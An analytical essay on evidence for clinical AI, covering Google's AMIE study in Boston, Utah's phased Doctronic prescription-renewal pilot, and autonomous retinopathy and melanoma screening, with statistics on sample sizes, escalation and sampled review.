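No test confirmed the final diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases, so a wrong diagnosis that doctors adopted from AMIE would be most likely to go unnoticed in these cases. If that happened in five of them, AMIE's list contained the right diagnosis in 83 of the 98 cases (85%) instead of 88 (90%). If it happened in ten, the figure would be 80%.

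An unreliable reference can also make the AI look worse. If AMIE had identified the asthma and the doctor had written "bronchitis", the panel might have marked AMIE wrong. The net effect is therefore unknown, but copying can only increase agreement, so I expect the 90% is somewhat too high.

The 46 cases with a confirming test are more reliable evidence, but they are imperfect because doctors chose the tests, sometimes after reading AMIE's list, and a test for one disease rarely reveals another that nobody suspected.

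A later study can reduce the problem in several ways. Doctors can record their own diagnosis before they open the AI's list. The team can withhold the list from a random half of the doctors and patients and score the AI only on that half. It can also phone patients whose symptoms went away without a test to check that the symptoms haven't returned.

### Whether 100 patients were enough

Brodeur and colleagues call their sample modest but consider it adequate for their primary outcomes of safety and feasibility. They chose the number to suit the clinic's patient volume and to allow comparison with earlier AMIE studies with actors. In a press release that TechTarget quotes, Adam Rodman said that AI tools must prove safe and acceptable in real care before researchers test whether they reduce clinicians' workload.

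The study was large enough to test feasibility, and a few thousand more patients would have added little on that question. Of the 114 patients who started a chat, 88% finished it (plus or minus about six percentage points). A technical fault affecting 5% of chats would have a more than 99% chance of appearing at least once in 100 chats. The team also learned that recruitment was slower than expected, which is why it raised the payment, and that clinicians returned far fewer surveys than patients did (61% against about 90%). Anyone planning a larger trial needs to know these things.

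A sample of 100 patients is enough to find common safety problems but not rare ones. Starting with 3,000 patients would also have been hard to justify when nobody knew whether the AI would cause trouble in one chat out of ten. The sample size is reasonable as long as nobody treats zero safety stops as proof that AMIE is safe in general.

### What reporting guidelines ask for

The AMIE team followed TRIPOD-LLM, a guideline for reporting medical studies of large language models. Two other guidelines more directly address the questions that readers of an early clinical study will have.

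DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline published in 2022, covers the first use of AI decision support with real patients. Researchers following it explain how they chose the number of patients, which version of the AI they used, and how they defined and looked for errors. They list the significant errors, with their frequency, apparent causes and possible effects on care. They also report how often users disagreed with the AI and how easy it was to use. If they change the AI during the study, they give the date, the reason and any change in performance that followed. Brodeur and colleagues give the timing and reason for AMIE's change of model, but say only that they expected the loss in performance to be minimal.

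The 2016 CONSORT extension for pilot trials is for randomised pilots, so it doesn't strictly apply to a study with one group, but much of it is still useful. Under the extension, researchers should state what they need to find out before the main trial, justify the sample size for that purpose and say how the pilot's results should change the main trial. They should also report any criteria they set in advance for deciding whether to go on to the main trial.

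Teams often write such criteria as a traffic light. The thresholds below are invented, and the last column shows how Boston would have done.

| Measure | Go ahead | Fix the problem first | Don't go ahead | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who finish the chat they started | 80% or more | 60–79% | Under 60% | 88% |
| Clinicians who read the notes before the visit | 80% or more | 50–79% | Under 50% | 73% of surveys |
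| Chats that the supervisor corrects or adds to | 5% or fewer | Over 5%, up to 15% | Over 15% | 3–6% |

In the last row, the team would go ahead if it counted three corrections, but would have to fix something first if it counted six. Unless someone sets the threshold and defines a correction beforehand, a team that wants to continue can choose the count that allows it to.

Brodeur and colleagues set in advance the criteria for stopping a chat, the pause after the first patients and the point at which recruitment would end. They don't specify in their methods section how many stops or corrections would have ruled out a larger trial. Schaekermann and Chen announced that trial on 3 February 2026, a month before the Boston results came out. Google had already seen strong signs of safety, they wrote, but outsiders couldn't yet check them.

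### The randomised study with Included Health

Google and Included Health are collaborating on the new study. According to Schaekermann and Chen, it will recruit consenting patients from across the United States and randomise them to compare the AI with standard clinical practice in virtual care. The study was still awaiting ethics board approval in February, and Google reported in June that it had launched. The American Hospital Association's *Google, Health Systems Collaborate on Evidence-Based AI* (2026) describes the study's aim as finding out how conversational AI affects virtual care. No results appear to be public as of early October 2026.

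Randomisation deals with the biggest weakness of the Boston study. If patients in the AI group are more satisfied or need fewer repeat visits, it is unlikely to be because they were younger or keener on technology, since the other group will be similar. Including patients from many places will also better show whether the results hold outside one teaching hospital.

The announcement doesn't give the number of patients, the main outcome, what the AI may tell patients or how clinicians will supervise it. These details determine what the study can show. With about 1,800 patients in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong diagnoses from 10% to 13%, but it would be far too small to detect a rise in a rare harm from one patient in 1,000 to two.

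If only the clinicians in the AI group of a randomised study read the AI's list, the list can influence only that group's records. A panel that relies on those records to set the reference diagnosis may then overestimate the accuracy of the AI group's diagnoses. Virtual care makes this bias harder to avoid, because nobody examines the patient in person and fewer diagnoses may get a confirming test.

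If clinicians check everything the AI produces, a good result will support using it with those checks. It won't show what happens without them.

### A checklist for reading a small supervised study

The answers below are for a study like Boston's, with about 100 patients, no control group and no safety stops.

| Claim | Does the study support it? |
|---|---|
| A clinic can recruit patients, run the chats and deliver the notes | Yes, for a similar clinic that pays its volunteers |
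| Supervisors would stop no more than about 3% of chats | Yes, for similar patients, supervisors and versions of the AI |
| Dangerous errors occur in no more than 3% of chats | Only if supervisors catch nearly all of them |
| Patients like using the AI | Partly, because they volunteered and knew a physician was watching |
| The AI's list usually includes the right diagnosis | Provisionally, and best judged on cases with a confirming test |
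| Serious harm affects fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients | No, that takes about 3,000 patients without a single harm |
| The AI improves patients' health or their relationship with their doctor | No, that takes a control group |
| The AI can recognise emergencies | No, because staff sent those patients elsewhere |
| The AI is safe without a supervisor | No, because every patient had one |

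## Moving from reviewed suggestions to autonomous decisions

In a pilot with the state of Utah, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions, and the plan is for its physicians to check less of the AI's work in stages. According to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report from October, a physician still has to approve every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy, so the pilot has only tested reviewed suggestions so far.

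### What the AI may renew

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out the terms of the pilot. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The pilot began in December, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, and the state announced it on 6 January 2026.

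A patient proves their identity online and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or its label. The system checks the details against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. The AI then asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, new illnesses and recent blood tests. If it finds nothing wrong, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days.

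The AI can't start a new drug or change a dose, and patients get a limited number of renewals before they have to see a clinician. The list of 192 drugs leaves out controlled substances, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company also left out injectables. Most of the drugs treat long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The list also includes blood thinners, and drugs that people often take only briefly, such as steroids and a cough medicine.

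The AI has to escalate a case to a physician if the request falls outside its guidelines, the case is complex, the information conflicts or there is a safety concern. For example, it must escalate if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a physician.

Renewing prescriptions is a sensible task to start with because a clinician has already chosen the drug and the patient has already taken it. But Doctronic's evidence from before the launch came from 500 urgent care telehealth visits, where its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its top diagnosis matched in 81%. Both of the company's founders were among the researchers. Those visits show little about whether the AI can tell when a long-standing prescription has become unsafe.

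### The three phases

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | What the AI's renewal is |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | A candidate suggestion |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | An autonomous decision |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals, each month | An autonomous decision |

The biggest change comes between phases one and two. Physicians review every renewal in both, but in phase two the patient may already have the tablets when the physician looks. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says this review will happen "soon after" the AI issues the prescription, which does not set a deadline. A day's delay may do no harm with a cholesterol tablet, but it could matter a lot for a patient who takes a blood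 thinner and has started bleeding.

The agreement specifies 250 patients in total and a review of every case in phase two, and Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the same terms. Two news reports differ from the agreement. Becker's reports that physicians check the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, and Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in phase two.

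The version in Becker's would have been a stronger test, because 250 renewals in each of the agreement's nine drug classes would mean 2,250 reviews. With only 250 patients, many of the 192 drugs may reach phase two without a single reviewed renewal. If each patient renewed one drug and all the drugs were equally popular, about 52 would have no reviewed renewals. Demand is uneven, so the number could well be higher, although patients who renew several drugs would lower it.

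The agreement also lists benchmarks but sets no pass marks for them. In phase one, the benchmarks are the share of requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. The state says the AI must show "consistent safety" before phase two begins, but doesn't define what counts as consistent.

Phase one has already taken most of the agreement's initial 12 months, which began when it was signed on 24 October 2025. The agreement can be extended once, by up to 12 months. Without the extension, the pilot would end before the AI had done much on its own.

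### The first five months

In May, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician then reviewed those cases, and at least one physician agreed with the AI on 97% of all recommended renewals. Physicians judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

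Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. This makes the percentages hard to interpret. The 91% would be uncertain by about four percentage points either way if there were 250 requests, and by about nine if there were only 50. The table shows what the percentages would mean for 250 requests.

| | AI recommended renewal | AI escalated |
|---|---|---|
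| First physician agreed | 164 | 48 |
| First physician disagreed | 16 | 22 |
| Total | 180 | 70 |

The 97% figure is less impressive than it looks, because the second physician reviewed only cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. The second physician sided with the AI in about six of every nine of these cases. If second physicians had reviewed all the recommended renewals and objected to 9% of them, as the first physicians did, they would have objected to another six in every 100, and both physicians would have approved only 85%.

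Physicians often disagree about such cases. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, says reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is a fair defence of the 91%, since no system can agree with all physicians when they disagree.

### Why agreement is not correctness

The physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. Suppose a man takes metformin for diabetes and his kidney function has worsened since his last blood test, but he feels fine. The AI asks about side effects, is told of none and recommends renewal. The physician reads the AI's notes, sees nothing wrong and approves. The case counts as agreement, although the dose may no longer be safe.

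To find such errors, a reviewer needs information that the AI didn't have. For a random sample of patients, a clinician could get the full medical record, phone the patient and decide on the renewal before seeing the AI's answer. This takes much longer than reading the AI's notes, but 100 of these reviews would give better evidence about safety than several hundred quick approvals.

Doctronic's own physicians are also a weak check. They work for a company that charges $4 per renewal and needs good results to reach the next phase. Even honest physicians may give the AI the benefit of the doubt, especially when they see its recommendation first. Doctronic also rated the risk in cases where its AI and physicians disagreed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, says none of these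 ratings went above "minor-to-moderate risk". Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident by then.

In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticised the pilot for having no plans for an independent evaluation. The state has since started one, which is also meant to validate Doctronic's data. No results appear to be public yet. The evaluation would be most useful if it also examined patients' records, because validating the data may only confirm that the company counted its physicians' approvals correctly.

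### Whether an AI knows when to escalate

After phase one, no physician looks at a renewal before it goes out unless the AI escalates it or the patient or pharmacist asks for a physician. The five-month results allow a rough estimate of how often the AI escalates when it should. In the example with 250 requests, physicians agreed with 48 escalations and wanted more information for 16 renewals. The AI therefore escalated 48 of the 64 cases, or 75%, that physicians thought needed more than a simple renewal. If only the renewals that both physicians questioned count as missed, the figure rises to about 90%, but this favours the AI because no second review of its escalations was reported. Neither figure includes cases like the man on metformin, which the physicians couldn't recognise either.

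Having an AI escalate cases when it is unsure makes the remaining cases safer only if its confidence tracks its accuracy, which AMIE's didn't in Boston. Suppose 50 of 1,000 renewal requests are unsafe, and an AI with this problem escalates the 280 it is least sure about to physicians. On average, those 280 include 14 of the unsafe requests, the same as if the AI had picked at random. The other 36 are among the 720 it renews, so 5% of the renewed requests are unsafe, the same share as without escalation.

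AMIE diagnoses new complaints, so Doctronic's AI may be better at judging its own limits. But a developer would have to show this by comparing the AI's confidence with correct answers that someone else established.

Fixed rules are easier to test. Utah has also approved a pilot with Legion Health, whose AI renews some psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce says this AI must hand over to a clinician in certain cases, such as suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or a request for a human. A tester can write 200 conversations in which patients mention a pregnancy in different ways and count how many the AI escalates. The rule still fails if the AI never asks about pregnancy, or if the patient doesn't know she is pregnant.

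A high escalation rate isn't necessarily a fault. The state says it welcomes overcaution in a new system and isn't in a hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would save physicians work, but the tuned system would no longer be the one they had reviewed. If the AI becomes less cautious just as physicians stop checking its decisions before release, more errors may get through.

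### What a sample can miss

In phase three, physicians will review 5–10% of renewals each month. If they pick 10% at random, a single harmful error has a 90% chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that the sample misses all of k harmful errors is about 0.9ᵏ.

| Harmful errors in a month | Chance of seeing none, 10% sample | Chance of seeing none, 5% sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% |
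| 5 | 59% | 77% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% |
| 30 | 4% | 21% |

Reviewing a 10% sample gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error if the AI has made about 29 errors in total. With a 5% sample, it would have to have made about 59. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. If reviewers recognise only half, a 10% sample works no better than a 5% sample with perfect reviewers.

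A monthly review also comes late. If the AI makes an error on the first day of the month, the patient may have finished a 30-day supply before anyone reads the case. Reviewing a sample of cases helps estimate how often the AI makes errors across thousands of renewals, but it does little to protect any one patient.

The team can learn more from the same number of reviews by choosing the sample according to risk. Suppose the AI makes 1,000 renewals a month, 50 of them for blood thinners. A random sample of 100 would include about five of those. With the same 100 reviews, the physicians could instead cover all 50 blood thinner renewals and 50 of the other 950. To estimate the overall error rate accurately, they would have to weight each group's error rate by its share of all renewals.

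Doctronic also plans for a language model to review every interaction. This could quickly catch obvious mistakes, such as a missed drug interaction. But if the reviewing model has similar weaknesses to the first, it will often miss the same things. It also has no more information about the patient's kidney function than the first model.

### The licensing board's objections

In a letter on 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. They wrote that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live.

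The board's best argument is that a renewal gives a clinician the chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and ask whether the drug is still the right one. Patients who keep renewing without this review may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Doctronic's AI can only renew or escalate, and it may never have a reason to escalate a patient who feels well on a mediocre drug. The physicians' 91% agreement doesn't answer this objection, because they were judging whether renewal was appropriate, and a renewal can be appropriate even when a better treatment exists.

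Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives a more immediate example in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*. A patient who comes in for a prescription renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and the clinician must work out whether the drug is causing it. Doctronic's AI asks about new symptoms but can't look at a rash.

The state replied the next day that it would not suspend the pilot. In the state's view, the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed physician reviewed every renewal before it went out. Medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, patients had to see a physician at regular intervals, and the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. Suspending the pilot would have ended data collection at the stage when it was safest.

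This is a good defence of phase one but not of phase two, because it relies on the check that phase two removes. The board also seems to have been right about consultation. When the state proposed tighter rules for several drugs two weeks later, it cited public comments by members of its medical and pharmacy boards. It could have had those comments before the launch. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, told Fierce Healthcare that his office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

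### Records and riskier drugs

The tighter rules appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026). Its main question is whether the AI should need access to a patient's full medical record. Surescripts can show that a patient collected a drug, but not the blood test, blood pressure reading or hospital letter that might be a reason to stop taking it.

The office chose to have Doctronic recommend the record or a free video visit with one of its clinicians, and note why patients decline. It also considered having Doctronic refuse to renew without one of the two, or leaving the process unchanged.

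Its strongest reason is that ordinary care often doesn't meet the stricter standard either. Covering doctors approve renewals from a queue with little individual review. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen. In Utah, a pharmacist can give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. Delay also harms patients. The memorandum cites an estimate of 125,000 American deaths a year linked to people not taking their medicines as prescribed, but Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes only about 30% of that problem to difficulty getting a prescription.

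According to the memorandum, the comparison is imperfect because a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them. In addition, this pilot covers long-term illness, for which past test results matter most.

Two of the office's other reasons are weaker. It says the strict option would shut out many patients and notes that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, but that option would exclude only those of them who refuse the free video visit. The office also says the list already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Later in the same document, though, it proposes requiring current laboratory results for some drugs on the list, namely blood thinners and the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone.

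These proposals are the most useful part of the memorandum for anyone designing a similar test:

- The AI should no longer renew flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat.
- Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, it should ask about bleeding, signs of a brain haemorrhage, new interacting drugs and planned procedures. Any "yes" goes to a physician. Patients also need a physician visit at about day 90 and a review twice a year after that.
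- It should never renew short, tapering courses of steroids by itself. Patients on long-term prednisone need a visit at day 60 and then every quarter.
- Patients on chlorthalidone need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a visit at day 90.

In later slides, the state reported that it had removed one drug from the list, clarified the process for others and improved the requirements for records. But HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) says the state removed two drugs.

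### Who is liable, and who gives the licence

When a physician approves a renewal, the patient can complain about or sue that physician. In later phases, the prescription will still carry a physician's name, but that physician may not have seen it. The agreement says the state won't discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on an AI's renewals. It doesn't take away an injured patient's right to sue the company.

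Doctronic tried to limit that right in its terms of service. According to the May memorandum, the terms stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied any doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Becker's reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance holding its AI to the same standard as a physician, but that insurance is of little use to a patient whose claim the contract blocks. The state proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot, and its slides report that the terms have changed to clarify liability.

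Courts haven't settled who pays when an AI prescribes wrongly, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet", according to Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. She considers most of the drugs in Utah's pilot low risk and worries more about scope creep, in which approval of one modest use soon leads to much larger ones.

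In its slides, Utah asks the licensing board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. In October, Nolla Health's app began writing first-time prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels, based on a scan of the patient's face. HealthDay reports that physicians will check prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued, and for the next 400 in weekly reviews afterwards, then at least 10% each month. The state has learned from the dispute, since Nolla met the licensing board before approval and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. These changes fix one of the main weaknesses of the Doctronic pilot.

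The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived its own rules and the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. That doesn't mean the FDA has found the system safe.

Utah is considering four longer-term models. An AI could work under a physician's supervision, earn its own licence, go through structured clinical trials, or be monitored continuously for as long as it is in use. The path to a licence would resemble a doctor's, with an FDA evaluation in place of medical school and a "digital residency" that the state monitors. Unlike a doctor, though, an AI can change overnight if the company replaces its model, so any licence would have to apply to a particular version and a particular task.

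### Narrow systems that already act alone

Some medical AI already makes decisions without a clinician reading each result. The best-known example screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the system, then called IDx-DR, in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. Staff at 10 primary care sites photographed the eyes of 900 patients. The AI determined only whether each patient had more than mild retinopathy. If so, the patient should see an eye specialist, and if not, return in a year.

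Of the 819 patients with usable results, 198 had the condition, and the AI detected it in 173 of them (87%). It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (90%). An independent reading centre had determined which patients had the condition, using more detailed images than the AI received. The researchers had fixed minimum targets in advance, at 85% for detecting the condition and 82.5% for clearing people without it. The FDA authorised the system in 2018.

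It still missed 25 people, about one in eight of those affected. A regulator can accept this because retinopathy usually progresses slowly and patients come back the following year. The same miss rate would be alarming in a system that decides who is having a heart attack.

Skin lesion assessment is harder because a missed melanoma can kill. Phillips, Marsden and colleagues (2019) tested an early version of a system called DERM in *Assessment of Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Detect Melanoma in Images of Skin Lesions*. The study included 514 patients at British hospitals. With photos from one type of smartphone, a threshold that caught every melanoma also correctly cleared about 65% of the other lesions. The researchers chose this threshold using the study's own results, so it could well miss a melanoma in a new group of patients. In 2025, NICE, the body that advises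 England's health service on treatments, recommended using DERM while hospitals collect more evidence, including on how well it works for people with black or brown skin.

This kind of testing is possible because the question is fixed. The input is a standard photo, the AI has only a few possible answers, and an independent expert or a biopsy can establish the right one. Researchers can then count the errors in a two-by-two table. The system can also reject a photo that is too blurred to assess, which is simpler than judging whether a conversation has left something out.

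Open triage has none of these advantages. The woman with the cough could have any of hundreds of conditions, and the AI's questions determine what it finds out. An illness can change overnight, and often nobody confirms the diagnosis. A trial big enough to measure the AI's accuracy on coughs would provide little evidence of its accuracy on headaches.

The prescription renewal pilot is somewhere in between. The AI can only renew or escalate, so its outputs are as limited as those in eye screening. But it has to find out much more about the patient, because many things could make a renewal unsafe, including a pregnancy, a fall or a new drug from another doctor.

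### What to require before removing each check

Each step towards autonomy removes a particular protection, so the evidence for that step should show that patients no longer need the protection. The table applies this to a system like Doctronic's.

| Change | Evidence to require first |
|---|---|
| From approval before release to review of every case afterwards | Independent clinicians with the full record find few unsafe renewals. The AI escalates nearly all test cases that should go to a physician. Staff can reach the patient and cancel a prescription before it does harm. |
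| From review of every case to a sample | Pharmacy, hospital and death records show no excess of harm. Reviewers catch most errors that the team plants among real cases. Higher-risk drugs stay under full review. |
| New drugs, new groups of patients or a new model | The new part goes back to approval before release. |
| Longer gaps between visits to a clinician | A comparison with ordinary care shows that patients don't stay on outdated treatment. |

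The number of cases should depend on the risk in each group of drugs. To rule out a rate of unsafe renewals above 1%, a team needs about 300 independently checked renewals with none found unsafe. For the same assurance in each of the nine classes on Utah's list, it needs about 2,700. It could start with the class that has the most renewals and add the others as they reach enough cases.

The 1,000 patients planned for phase two are too few to rule out rare serious harm. Even if none of them is seriously harmed, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would be 300 people a year if the system saw 100,000 patients annually. This is a good reason to increase the number of patients slowly after each step, even if every result so far looks fine.

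The AI shouldn't have to be perfect, since physicians who renew prescriptions from a queue aren't. To compare them, the team can give independent reviewers a mix of AI and physician renewals, with the full records but without saying who made each decision. If the reviewers find unsafe renewals in 2% of the AI's cases and 4% of the physicians', there is a strong case for giving the AI more independence. If those rates are reversed, the AI shouldn't get more independence, even with a 91% agreement rate.

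The team should also remove one check at a time and write down which results would lead them to restore it. Utah can end its pilot at any time and for any reason, but the agreement doesn't set an error rate at which physicians would go back to approving every renewal. With such a rule, the state could restore the check after a month with too many errors, without first deciding whether the whole pilot had failed.
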